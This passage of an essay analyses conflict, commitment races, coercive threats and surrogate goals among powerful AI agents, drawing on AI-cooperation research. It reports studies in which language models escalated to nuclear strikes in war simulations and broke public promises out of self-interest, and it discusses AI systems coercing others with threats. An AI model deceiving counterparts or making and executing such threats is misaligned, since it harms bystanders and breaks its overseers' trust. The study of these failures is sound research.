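Gloor keeps the ranking but denies that it settles what people should do. Gloor argues that morality includes duties to respect other people's life goals as well as care for those who suffer, and almost nobody wants to be killed. Gloor tells downside-focused altruists not to increase extinction risk and to look for cooperative ways to reduce future suffering. DiGiovanni adds that violence would discredit the cause and might cause a catastrophe short of extinction, with more suffering afterwards.

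The warnings about reputation and backfire depend on circumstances, and would carry little weight with someone who was certain they could kill everyone painlessly and at once. The duty to respect other people's goals would still apply to that person. Moral uncertainty is another reason for restraint, since someone who gives negative utilitarianism a 60% chance of being right should hesitate before an irreversible act that nearly every other theory condemns. By the same reasoning, people who are sure the future will be wonderful should take s-risks more seriously than they do.

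A later paper, *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025), does not use the utilitarian sum at all. It starts from the ethics of imposing risk. It may be right to drive a little recklessly to get an injured person to hospital, but not merely to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Exposing people to the risk of extreme suffering is especially hard to justify when they have not consented and the benefit goes to others who were not badly off. Knutsson thinks large-scale space settlement for the sake of future happiness fits this description, because the miserable inhabitants of a bad future would be different individuals from the happy inhabitants of a good one.

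Knutsson says involuntary extinction should be treated as mass death. On this view, ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because more people die, and the end of the species doesn't make the outcome any worse. This gives a suffering-focused order its own reason to forbid anyone from deliberately wiping out humanity, whatever the value of w. Knutsson adds that measures against extinction should also reduce, or at least not increase, the risk of suffering on a vast scale (s-risk). Avoiding great wars meets this condition, as do AI safety mechanisms that also reduce s-risks. Founding distant colonies as insurance against a disaster on Earth probably would not.

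## Why conflict between powerful agents is added to the list

Almost everyone who thinks about stabilizing orders wants to avoid great wars, yet the MIRI draft agreement contains no general rule against them. The draft predicts that a halt on superintelligence would remove one important reason for fighting. People who give priority to suffering have reason to ask for such a rule, because powerful AI systems could fight terrible wars that humanity would survive, even while faithfully serving their owners.

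Conflict here means a costly failure of bargaining. Two parties want the same thing, fail to agree on how to share it, and do something that leaves both worse off than an agreement they could have reached. Economists call a change that benefits somebody and harms nobody a Pareto improvement, so in any conflict the parties have missed at least one. This definition is very broad, since DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* counts litigation and algorithmic trading as bargaining, along with diplomacy between national AI projects. No order could forbid every failed deal, so a ban on conflict would need a threshold of harm.

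### Why rational parties fight

Suppose two states dispute a territory that each values at 100. The first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would do each side damage worth 20. On average, the first state would get 60 − 20 = 40 from a war and the second would get 40 − 20 = 20. Both would do better under any peaceful division that gave the first state more than 40 and less than 80. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon gave three now-standard explanations for why rational states might still fight.

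One is private information. If the first state thinks it has a 90% chance of winning and the second thinks it has a 70% chance, the first will hold out for at least 70 and the second for at least 50, and there is only 100 to divide. Exchanging information would help, but each side gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

States may also fight because one of them cannot commit itself to a future agreement. If everyone expects the first state's chance of winning to rise to 90% next year, the second state would then expect 10 − 20 = −10 from a war, so the first could demand the whole territory. The first state can promise today not to make that demand, but nothing will hold it to the promise, so the second state does better by fighting now for an expected 20.

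Fearon's third explanation is that the parties can't divide some stakes, such as a throne or a holy site. Robert Powell later pointed out that they could draw lots for the prize, with odds that matched their chances in a war, and avoid the damage of fighting. But the loser might fight anyway, so this explanation leads back to the commitment problem.

The Center on Long-Term Risk uses a similar list for AI, but leaves out indivisible stakes and adds three causes. Agents may misread each other's actions and retaliate for an attack that never happened. They may bind themselves to incompatible demands. They may also have no interest in agreement, and perhaps even want to hurt the other side for its own sake. Every cause on the Center's list except this last one could produce a catastrophe between AI systems that do just what their owners want. An order that dissolved once researchers had solved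 alignment would therefore leave most of the causes in place.

Advanced AI might weaken some of the causes of conflict. Systems that could inspect each other's code would find it harder to bluff, and a simulator that both sides trusted could supply the odds for a lottery to settle the dispute. But the Center doubts that intelligence alone will give agents accurate beliefs about each other. Different models of a rival may fit the same data, particularly when the rival has reason to hide its motives.

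AI's effect on commitment could make conflict either less or more likely. An AI that can bind its successor to honour a treaty can make the kind of credible promise that Fearon's rising state could not. But Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that transparency also makes aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive. Rapid progress in AI could also shift power between states within months, which would give them more reason to attack early. And if developers train many agents in competition with each other, the training might reward spite for some of the same reasons evolution seems to have rewarded it in humans. A taste for revenge, for instance, shows opponents that an agent will accept losses to win a dispute.

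### Two demands for 60%

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center published in 2026, gives a simple example of how commitments could cause a war that nobody wants. Two AIs dispute a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Each AI can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, so both may lock in the demand before either sees what the other has done.

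Suppose the resource is worth 100. Two flexible AIs split it evenly. A flexible AI gives way to one that has bound itself. If both have bound themselves, they fight, and each ends up with 10.

| | Second AI stays flexible | Second AI binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| First AI stays flexible | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| First AI binds itself | 60, 40 | 10, 10 |

If the second AI binds itself with probability q, the first expects 60 − 50q from binding itself and 50 − 10q from staying flexible. Binding is better whenever q is below 25%. If both AIs bind themselves 25% of the time, neither gains by changing its behaviour, and they clash in one case out of 16. Each then expects 47.5, a little less than the 50 it would get from an even split.

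The AIs may not reach this balance. If each thinks the other has only a 10% chance of binding itself, both will bind themselves, and a clash is certain. DiGiovanni deliberately avoids assuming that agents have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments, and considers this one of the most important starting points for a theory of AI bargaining.

Slow verification also makes a clash more likely. Suppose each AI picks a random moment within a ten-day period to bind itself, and refrains if it has already seen the other's commitment. If verification takes a day, the chance that both bind themselves is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If it takes an hour, the chance is below 1%. But each AI would like to be first, and if that shortens the period to two days, the chance with a one-day delay rises to 75%.

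An AI could instead commit to demand 60% unless it finds that the other AI has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni explains that this may not help, because an AI known to back down gives its rival a reason to demand more. Each may therefore decide to keep its commitment unconditional.

The calculation so far covers only the two bargainers. Suppose a clash also causes 10,000 units of harm, on the same scale, to people living in the disputed region or digital minds working there. With one clash in 16, these bystanders expect to lose 625, while the two AIs together expect to lose 5. The AIs will still bind themselves whenever q is below 25%, because that threshold depends only on their own payoffs. Even if they became careful enough to clash only once in a thousand times, the bystanders would still expect to lose 10.

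### Which wars each list forbids

An extinction-focused list needs to cover only wars that could kill or permanently disempower humanity. A suffering-focused list also covers wars that humanity would survive, if they would cause or prolong great suffering.

One war might kill everybody within a day. In another, two AI-run powers might fight for a century and torment captured populations on an unprecedented scale, then make peace and rebuild. A drafter concerned only with extinction would forbid the first war but have no reason to forbid the second. Ord's broader standard would also allow the second, provided civilization recovered its full potential. A suffering-focused drafter would forbid both and might consider the second much worse.

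The Center on Long-Term Risk considers catastrophic conflict one of the most plausible ways astronomical suffering could arise. It also argues that people with no special concern for suffering should care about conflict, because war can cause extinction, make other existential risks worse, or waste so much that civilization falls far short of its potential. Suffering-focused values therefore make the most difference in judging wars that do little lasting damage to humanity's prospects.

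*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 agenda, is about designing AI systems that cooperate better. The Center's *Research* page still describes it as influential on the Center's priorities. The Center has not drafted a ban on wars between powerful agents. Such a ban is an inference from its reasons for this work, and it would be hard to draft. The United Nations Charter already forbids states to use force against each other, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorizes it, and wars continue. A blanket ban would also protect a regime that tortured its own population from anyone who wanted to stop it by force. People who care most about suffering would presumably want an exception for that case, but aggressors would then try to use it.

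A rule against attacking also comes too late for the two AIs in the 60% example. Neither wants a war, and by the time the fighting starts their successors have no choice. An enforcer would have to act earlier, either by preventing rivals from existing or by regulating how they bind themselves.

### Removing rivals, or regulating their commitments

Even setting aside what it might do with its power, a singleton would end conflict between equals only once it was dominant. Rivals who see one coming have the motive Fearon describes for attacking while they still can. If they build it together instead, they have to bargain over its values. In DiGiovanni's example, two agents are choosing a successor's values. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused.

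Alternatively, the order could leave the rivals in place and regulate their commitments. It might require them to register every binding demand publicly, or to wait before a demand takes effect so that the other side can respond. These rules are inferences from the 60% example, where cutting the verification delay from a day to an hour removed most of the danger.

Rules on commitments would be hard to enforce because an AI can bind itself indirectly. DiGiovanni's model allows an agent to hand its remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular theory of rational choice, or to write bargaining norms into an auditable specification of its behaviour. Inspectors would have to recognize such commitments inside ordinary training runs. An agent might also deliberately avoid learning about its rival's commitments, so that the rival would gain nothing by committing first. If both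 agents did this, neither would read the registry of commitments.

A broad ban on binding commitments would also prevent useful ones. Two AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, could each promise to cooperate with anyone who had made the same promise. A good rule would have to permit such promises while stopping the race to demand 60%.

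### Safe Pareto improvements

Another way is to let the parties bargain as hard as before but change what happens when they fail to agree. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. They imagine two countries that leave a dispute to brilliant representatives, and argue that war remains possible because the representatives may not settle on the same solution.

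A simulated war is the easiest safe Pareto improvement to picture. The parties make the same demands as before, but if talks fail, they simulate the war and honour the result. In the territorial dispute, the first state would have a 60% chance of getting the territory and the second a 40% chance, so their expected payoffs would be 60 and 40 instead of 40 and 20. The stronger state keeps its advantage, and nobody has to decide what a fair division would be. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent. Surrogate goals, which redirect threats at something harmless, are another kind of safe Pareto improvement.

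The parties do have to agree on the simulator, and each has an interest in one that overrates its own army. *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), a seminar announcement from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes the general difficulty. Players may not know or agree on what would happen by default, and posturing may keep them from revealing what they believe. The proposed solution is a new game with the same strategic structure but better payoffs, so players can see that it is an improvement without predicting the outcome.

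Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that others can check by watching what the players do, including promises never to take certain actions. Such promises may suit treaty inspectors, who could check them without reading an AI's source code.

Even if everybody would benefit from a scheme, each party still has to want to join it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which each party would want to. In its running example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between two people. The first person prefers slot 1 and the second prefers slot 2, and each values their favourite slot at 3 and any other at 1. If the assistants don't agree, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each assistant might insist on its person's favourite slot because it expects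 the other to give way.

In the paper's setup, each assistant has a program that can read the other's program. The programs first work out what would happen under their ordinary strategies. If that would be wasteful, each program produces a set of better outcomes that it would accept. This set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, the programs take an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, they follow their ordinary strategies.

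Their main theorem guarantees each player a minimum payoff, called the Pareto meet minimum. This is the player's lowest payoff among the outcomes that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. For the meeting, those outcomes are slots 1 and 2, so each person is guaranteed at least 1, the same as if their assistant had given way.

Suppose an assistant adds fallback outcomes to its set, but only ones that are no better for the other side than giving way completely. The other side then gains nothing extra by being stubborn, so the offer gives it no reason to bargain harder. The assistant loses nothing by making the offer, which may save both people from getting 0. Macé and colleagues apply this result to mutually assured destruction and conclude that two powers will avoid annihilation if both would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated.

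The guarantee is much weaker for ordinary wars. In the territorial dispute, a state that surrendered completely would get 0, while the expected payoffs from war are 40 and 20. Both payoffs are above the states' guaranteed minimum, so the theorem does not rule out the war, even though both states would prefer the lottery. Compared with an extinction-focused list, a suffering-focused list adds long, cruel wars that each side would rather fight than surrender.

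The theorem also assumes that the players commit independently of each other, can read and trust each other's programs, and know each other's payoffs. It further assumes that no player expects the others to punish a willingness to renegotiate. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument holds without simultaneous commitment, but wants to check this more carefully. The published algorithm also needs repair because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which an opponent can exploit by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this, though DiGiovanni has not yet formally confirmed it.

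In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk listed three reasons why an agent might prefer to stay out of such a scheme. First, making conflict less damaging encourages agents to demand more. Suppose the AIs in the 60% example agree that if both have bound themselves, each will get 40 instead of 10. Both would gain if their behaviour stayed the same. But an AI that binds itself now gets 60 against a flexible opponent and 40 against a bound one, while a flexible AI gets 50 against a flexible opponent and 40 against a bound one. Both therefore bind themselves and get 40 each, less than the 47.5 they expected when clashes were dangerous. Bystanders are better off because the two AIs don't fight, unless one of them meets a rival outside the scheme.

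DiGiovanni considers two conditions that might prevent this. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had not joined. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would not join. An AI would meet the first condition but fail the second if it demanded 60% whether or not its counterpart joined, but would have demanded only 50% had it known in advance that the counterpart would refuse. Researchers have not settled whether the second condition is necessary.

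The Center's second reason is that opting out can signal aggressiveness. The third is that the parties may insist on different improvements. One state might accept only a lottery with 60:40 odds while the other accepts only a coin toss, which would leave them still without an agreement.

Developers could also rule out these schemes by accident. If they forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war then kills the humans, the AI can no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals* puts the work on safe Pareto improvements at only about 2.5 full-time positions.

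### Protection for third parties

The formal definition of a safe Pareto improvement includes only the payoffs of the agents who bargain. Bystanders often benefit too, for example when the agents simulate a war instead of fighting one that would destroy bystanders' homes. But the definition doesn't guarantee this, and it is easy to construct cases where bystanders don't benefit.

In the negotiation with the doomsday device, DiGiovanni suggests that both agents could fall back on attempting a takeover without doomsday devices. Both prefer this to the device going off, and so would nearly everyone else, but people caught in the attempts would still suffer. Two powers could also avoid a war by agreeing to share a third party's land and expel its inhabitants. And if the bargainers simulated a war instead of fighting one, and the simulation were detailed enough to contain minds that could feel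 pain, they would have replaced one source of suffering with another.

DiGiovanni and colleagues extend their theorem to any number of players, which would protect third parties able to submit programs of their own. Animals can't do that, and neither can digital minds whose owners don't let them. Because a suffering-focused order counts these bystanders' suffering, it would need a separate rule about which fallback outcomes the bargainers may choose. None of these authors proposes one.

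### Experiments on commitment and escalation

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk tested a learning method called LOLA on agents trained separately, as rival developers might train them. The agents did well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome. They often did badly in a repeated game about two people who want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. The experiment was small and abstract, but it reproduced the problem in the 60% example, in which agents that can cooperate may still disagree about which cooperative outcome to choose.

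Project Kahn, a simulation of nuclear crises described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), put language models under more pressure. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to thermonuclear launch. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the affected model was told that this was an accident.

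No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Conflict sped up when both sides had high credibility, which suggests that believable commitments may not keep the peace by themselves. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

Deadlines changed the results. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games against other models but only 33% of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% to 75%. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline threatened it with defeat. An enforcer that tested an AI only in negotiations without a deadline could badly misjudge how it would act under one.

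Project Kahn consisted of only 21 games, with models that are no longer the most capable. Every game ended with a winner, by knockout in 86% of cases and otherwise on the final balance between the states, so compromise was probably less attractive than it would be to a real government. Payne also cites a comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That makes it harder to attribute the results entirely to Project Kahn's design.

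A treaty between AI agents also could not rely on their promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that commit to an action in public but can deviate in private, and found that frontier models easily break such promises out of self-interest. Better verification would help, but it would also let the agents make the rigid commitments that cause conflict.

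The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun testing whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements (*Summer Update 2026*, 2026). In *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) sets out a workflow for extending these tests and a rough standard for what counts as an unambiguous failure. The first aim is to find clear examples, starting with simple conversations and moving towards simulations such as Project Kahn. DiGiovanni expects that such failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how much tests of today's models can show about later ones.

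DiGiovanni hopes to share the results with safety teams at AI companies, but wants any changes to fix these narrow failures without altering how a model bargains in general. Training a model to demand less would make it easier to exploit, while training it to demand more would lead to more conflicts.

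## Why coercive threats are added, and whether a ban on them can be stated

Safe Pareto improvements reduce the damage when bargaining fails, but they still let the bargainers threaten each other. People who give priority to reducing suffering have a reason to forbid the threats too. A threatener promises to make somebody worse off, so anyone drafting a ban has to say what "worse" is relative to.

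Warnings, offers and announcements of lawful sanctions have nearly the same form as coercive threats. Suppose a state is building a dam. A neighbour who points out that the rock under the dam is unstable is giving a warning, because the neighbour has no control over the collapse. A neighbour who promises to buy electricity if the builder lowers the wall is making an offer. A court that orders the builder to pay compensation or lose its licence is announcing a lawful sanction. A neighbour who says it will bomb the dam unless the builder hands over a province is making a threat. These statements are harder to tell apart when speakers control the outcome they predict. An employer who says that a pay rise will close the factory may be using the same words to forecast bankruptcy or to announce a planned punishment.

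Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" set the terms for most later philosophy on the subject. In the simplified version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, P coerces Q into not doing A if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from choosing A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, P will respond to A by doing something that makes A less attractive to Q than not doing it.
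4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Q holds back partly to make P's response less likely.

Under Nozick's fifth condition, P has not coerced Q if Q defies the threat and P carries it out. A treaty that adopted this condition would exempt all executed threats, which are the main concern of a suffering-focused order. The condition may still suit a court deciding whether to excuse something Q did under pressure. According to Kiener, in *Coercion*, many theorists who focus on the coercer reject the condition and treat coercion as a technique that may or may not work, as a ban would also have to do.

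### The baseline problem

The third condition does not separate threats from offers, because "P will do C if and only if Q does A" describes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. The usual solution compares the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, the situation the recipient would otherwise be in. A robber's victim who keeps her wallet gets hurt, which is worse than her baseline, while a customer who turns down a package holiday is no worse off than before.

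Nozick's baseline was the normal or expected course of events, but "expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick chose whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, and the slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal counts as a threat.

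Michael Gorr replied that if the recipient's preferences settle the hard cases, they should settle all of them. Customers would prefer free electricity, so on this view a power company coerces people when it cuts them off for not paying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* add that Gorr accepts the even odder result that Smith coerces Jones if he offers, for a fee, to change a television habit Jones disapproves of.

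Alan Wertheimer used a moral baseline throughout. He held that a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, and that it coerces only if they also have no reasonable choice but to give in. Harry Frankfurt had a different objection to Nozick's baseline. The teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) explains that a merchant who raises prices makes customers worse off than they were, but has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt instead asks how the recipient would have fared without the proposer's contribution.

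Each baseline would cause problems in a treaty. If the order used the usual course of events as its baseline, a regime that already tortured its prisoners could legally demand something from them in return for stopping, while one that had never tortured anyone could not threaten to start. A moral baseline avoids this, but the signatories would first have to agree on what they owe to prisoners, animals and digital minds.

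### Blackmail, nuclear deterrence and mistreated animals

Blackmail is a hard case for the moral baseline. Suppose someone will report a crime to the police unless the criminal enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is legitimate, and the criminal has no right to have the crime kept secret, so the report would not leave them worse off than they ought to be. Kiener reports that some philosophers therefore also count a proposal as illegitimate if it unduly connects a legitimate act to a demand. States would struggle to agree on what "unduly" means, since they routinely link aid, trade and military support to unrelated concessions.

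In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to destroy an attacker's cities. It demands only that its rival refrain from something already wrong, but most people in those cities would have attacked nobody. Judging the threat against the moral baseline therefore gives different results for the government and the civilians. Political scientists distinguish deterrence, meant to keep a rival from acting, from compellence, meant to make it change what it is doing. A treaty that allowed only deterrence would favour whoever held disputed territory when it was signed.

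The third case comes from Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025). Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Wertheimer's test depends on whether Bob is wronged, such as by a violation of his rights. But Alice would be hurting the animals, and Bob has no ordinary right to decide how she treats animals she owns. To cover this case, a ban would have to include harm to third parties, even those without legal standing.

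Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that, whatever Bob chooses, he will probably think the world worse than if Alice had never been involved. This comparison is close to Frankfurt's test. A farmer who already keeps animals in cages and would free them for a fee also fails that test. Yet Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay gives buying a caged bird to release it as an example of trade for moral reasons. A strict ban based on the test would outlaw some of the simplest ways to reduce suffering.

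| Proposal | Compared with what usually happens | Compared with what others are owed | Compared with the proposer's absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the trial or I report your crime | Depends how often such crimes come to light | No threat without an extra condition | Threat |
| Attack us and we destroy your cities | No threat if everyone expects retaliation | Threat to civilians, arguably not to their government | Threat |
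| Pay me or I start mistreating animals | Threat | Threat only if harm to animals counts | Threat |
| Pay me and I stop mistreating mine | Offer | Threat only if harm to animals counts | Threat |

Motive may be a better guide. The farmer keeps animals to sell meat, whereas a trapper who catches birds only because kind people pay to free them is extorting those people. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes the threatened act as one the threatener would "otherwise not be interested in". Inspectors would then have to establish what an agent would have done if nobody could pay it. This might be feasible for an AI whose code they could read and test.

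An agent could defeat that test by changing its own motives. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, expects that some groups might modify themselves to produce things others find terrible unless they are paid not to. An AI that had come to want cruelty for its own sake could sell its restraint as an ordinary service. The order would therefore also have to forbid acquiring such desires for profit.

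### The argument for a ban

The case for banning these threats has four premises:

1. Anyone who cares about suffering and controls something others want can be pressed by a threat to create it.
2. Creating a great deal of suffering may be cheap.
3. Some threateners will carry out their threats.
4. Bad things may count for more than good things.

If all four are true, agents who use a small share of the world's resources to carry out threats could cancel out the value of everything else. An order would then have good reason to prevent such threats, even if this required considerable sacrifices.

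The first premise is hard to dispute. Alice can use animals to threaten Bob even if she has no interest in them herself, and if Bob cared less about them, she would have less to threaten him with. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

There is less evidence for the second premise. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that threatening a specific harm generally gives more leverage for the same resources than threatening to destroy or withhold something good. But nobody knows what resources it would take to create suffering in digital minds, and if engineers can make joy as intense as agony, creating either one might take about the same amount.

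The third premise matters most and is the hardest to quantify. A threat that always worked would never need to be carried out, so threats are executed only when bargaining fails. The private information and incompatible commitments that lead to war could also cause bargaining to fail here, but nobody has a good estimate of how often they would.

In the weighting model, the future's value depends heavily on that frequency. Let x be the share of resources that goes into executed threats, and suppose that all other resources produce happiness as efficiently as the threats produce suffering. If suffering has weight w, the future's value is (1 − x) − wx. This is zero when x = 1/(1 + w), which is 1/21, or about 4.8%, for w = 20.

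| Weight on suffering | Value if 1% of resources go to executed threats | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 95% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 79% | 4.8% |
| 100 | −1% | 1.0% |

The break-even share falls if suffering takes fewer resources to produce than happiness. If a unit of resources creates ten times as much suffering as happiness, the share is 4.8% even with a weight of 2. Successful extortion also lowers the share. If w is 20 and targets surrender 30% of all resources for uses that create no value, the total reaches zero when executed threats use 3.3% of resources.

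The rows for weights of 1 and 100 match an illustration by Moorhouse and MacAskill, who do not assume a suffering-focused view. In a footnote to the introduction of the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill (2025) puts the weight of bads at about 4 to 10 times that of goods, after allowing for moral uncertainty. At those weights, executed threats that used 1% of resources would reduce the future's value by 5 to 11%. He tentatively suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than reducing s-risks.

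Moorhouse and MacAskill's question is whether groups with different values could trade their way to a "mostly-great" future, one at least half as good as the best we could feasibly reach. Their answer varies with the moral view. Assuming that executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources, they judge the prospects as follows:

| Moral view | Bads don't weigh heavily against goods | Bads weigh heavily |
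|---|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling, and goods and bads offset each other first | Likely | Unlikely |
| Value has a ceiling, and goods and bads count separately | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Value has no ceiling | Uncertain | Unlikely |

The outlook in the middle row is poor even for people who give suffering no special weight. If goods and bads count separately, the goods reach their ceiling and stop adding value while the bads keep accumulating. If the bads have a floor at least as deep as the ceiling is high, society will probably reach both, and the future is worth zero at most. If they have no floor, the total will probably be negative. In the bottom-left cell, two groups each want as many resources as possible for different purposes. They have little to gain from trade even without threats, so threats are not the main obstacle.

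Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that people should try hard to prevent value-destroying threats, even if this requires sacrifices, because most of the views they consider are vulnerable to such threats. They do not propose a ban. They also say that they have not studied threats closely, and that researchers publish little about them because learning about them can make threats more likely.

### Refusing every demand

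Targets might not need a ban if they could refuse to give in. Suppose a threatener gains 100 if the target gives in and loses 10 by carrying out the threat if the target refuses. If the threatener always follows through, the threat is worth making whenever the target gives in more than one time in eleven. Threats therefore remain worthwhile even if targets concede only occasionally, but not if targets are known never to concede.

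Such a policy deters threateners who understand it, believe it and care only about what they can extract from this target. Others will go ahead because they think the target is bluffing, committed themselves to the threat before they learned of the policy, or want a reputation that frightens other targets. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, adds that a threatener might punish the target to discourage anyone from adopting such policies. The punishment would harm whatever the target really values.

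A policy of refusing to give in to threats can reduce the number of threats made but increase the number carried out. Suppose threateners always follow through when refused, and a target who used to receive 100 threats gave in to 80, so 20 were carried out. If refusing every threat deters 70 of them, the remaining 30 are all carried out. Under this assumption, refusal reduces the number of threats carried out only if it deters a larger share of threats than the target used to give in to.

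This comparison leaves out the resources extortionists gain from concessions and the further threats those resources may make possible. Refusal looks better over a long period or across many targets. But for somebody with a high w, the harm from the extra threats carried out could easily outweigh the benefits of refusing. This result is uncomfortable because it makes that person a better target.

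A government can make refusal more believable by taking the decision away from the victim. Italy did this with kidnapping in 1991, when it began freezing the assets of victims' families so they could not pay. The families' interests conflicted with the public's, and a stabilizing order that forbade Bob to save the animals would involve a similar conflict.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a harmless extra goal given to an agent so that others aim their threats at it. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in 2017.

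In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays. Alice then changes her values so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, and she convinces Bob that she means it. Bob now threatens to make the sphere instead. He loses nothing by switching, because Alice gives in as often as she would have before. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes a platinum sphere instead of killing her.

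Bob may still extort money, since the device only makes executed threats harmless. But in the weighting model, with w at 20 and 4.8% of resources going to executed threats, deflecting all of them onto harmless targets would raise the future's value from zero to 95% of the maximum. Deflecting nine in ten would raise it to 86%.

Baumann sets several conditions for a good surrogate goal. It must not distract Alice when nobody is threatening her, which is why she picks an object that never occurs naturally. It should be unrelated to her real goals, because otherwise one act could attack both. Her aversion should grow with the size of the sphere, so that Bob can strengthen his threat by making a bigger one instead of adding a death threat. Adopting the goal should also leave threats about as attractive to Bob as before, since he would have a reason to punish her for adopting it if threats became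 less attractive, and she would lose more to extortion if they became more so.

Alice will also be tempted to delete the new goal or to protect it with another surrogate. Yudkowsky rejected a similar decoy because an AI would remove it. Baumann thinks an agent could solve this if it also cared about keeping its modified values, but says the right form of commitment is unclear.

Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes two further ways that surrogate goals can fail. First, Bob may have private information that platinum is unusually expensive for him and murder is easy, in which case he will threaten murder instead of the sphere. Alice can make the surrogate more attractive to threaten, but this weakens her bargaining position. Second, Bob may not believe that Alice has the surrogate goal, because people judge what others value by watching what they do. Alice avoids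 death every day and never does anything to prevent spheres, so Bob has good evidence that she wants to live and none that she cares about spheres. AI systems with transparent goals might avoid this second problem.

DiGiovanni suggests compensating a threatener who has doubts about using a surrogate threat. Alice could treat a surrogate threat that costs Bob 100 to carry out as seriously as an ordinary threat that costs him 110. Bob then saves a little by threatening the sphere, which may outweigh his doubts. DiGiovanni also argues that the order of decisions may matter, because an agent that sets its demands before adopting the surrogate goal does not yet care whether the harmless threats are carried out and may demand too much.

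When there are many agents, the targets of threats have to coordinate their surrogate goals. Suppose Alice's relatives also want her to live, and each adopts a different surrogate goal. A death threat pressures the whole family, while a threat to make one sphere pressures only one person, so Bob may go back to the death threat. Baumann proposes a shared scheme that assigns similar surrogates to similar real goals. But an agent might gain by leaving the scheme for a rarer surrogate that fewer people threaten.

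Oesterheld and colleagues carried out what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals in language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and tried to make models respond to both the same way. One method used a prompt explaining the idea, and another fine-tuned the model on its own answers to the ordinary threats. A third used three separate prompts to detect a money-burning threat, translate it into the ordinary one and answer the translation. The last prompt did not include the fact that the real threat was harmless. A variant of this method also fine-tuned the model for the translation step.

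Fine-tuning matched the ordinary responses best, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that its three-step results covered only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

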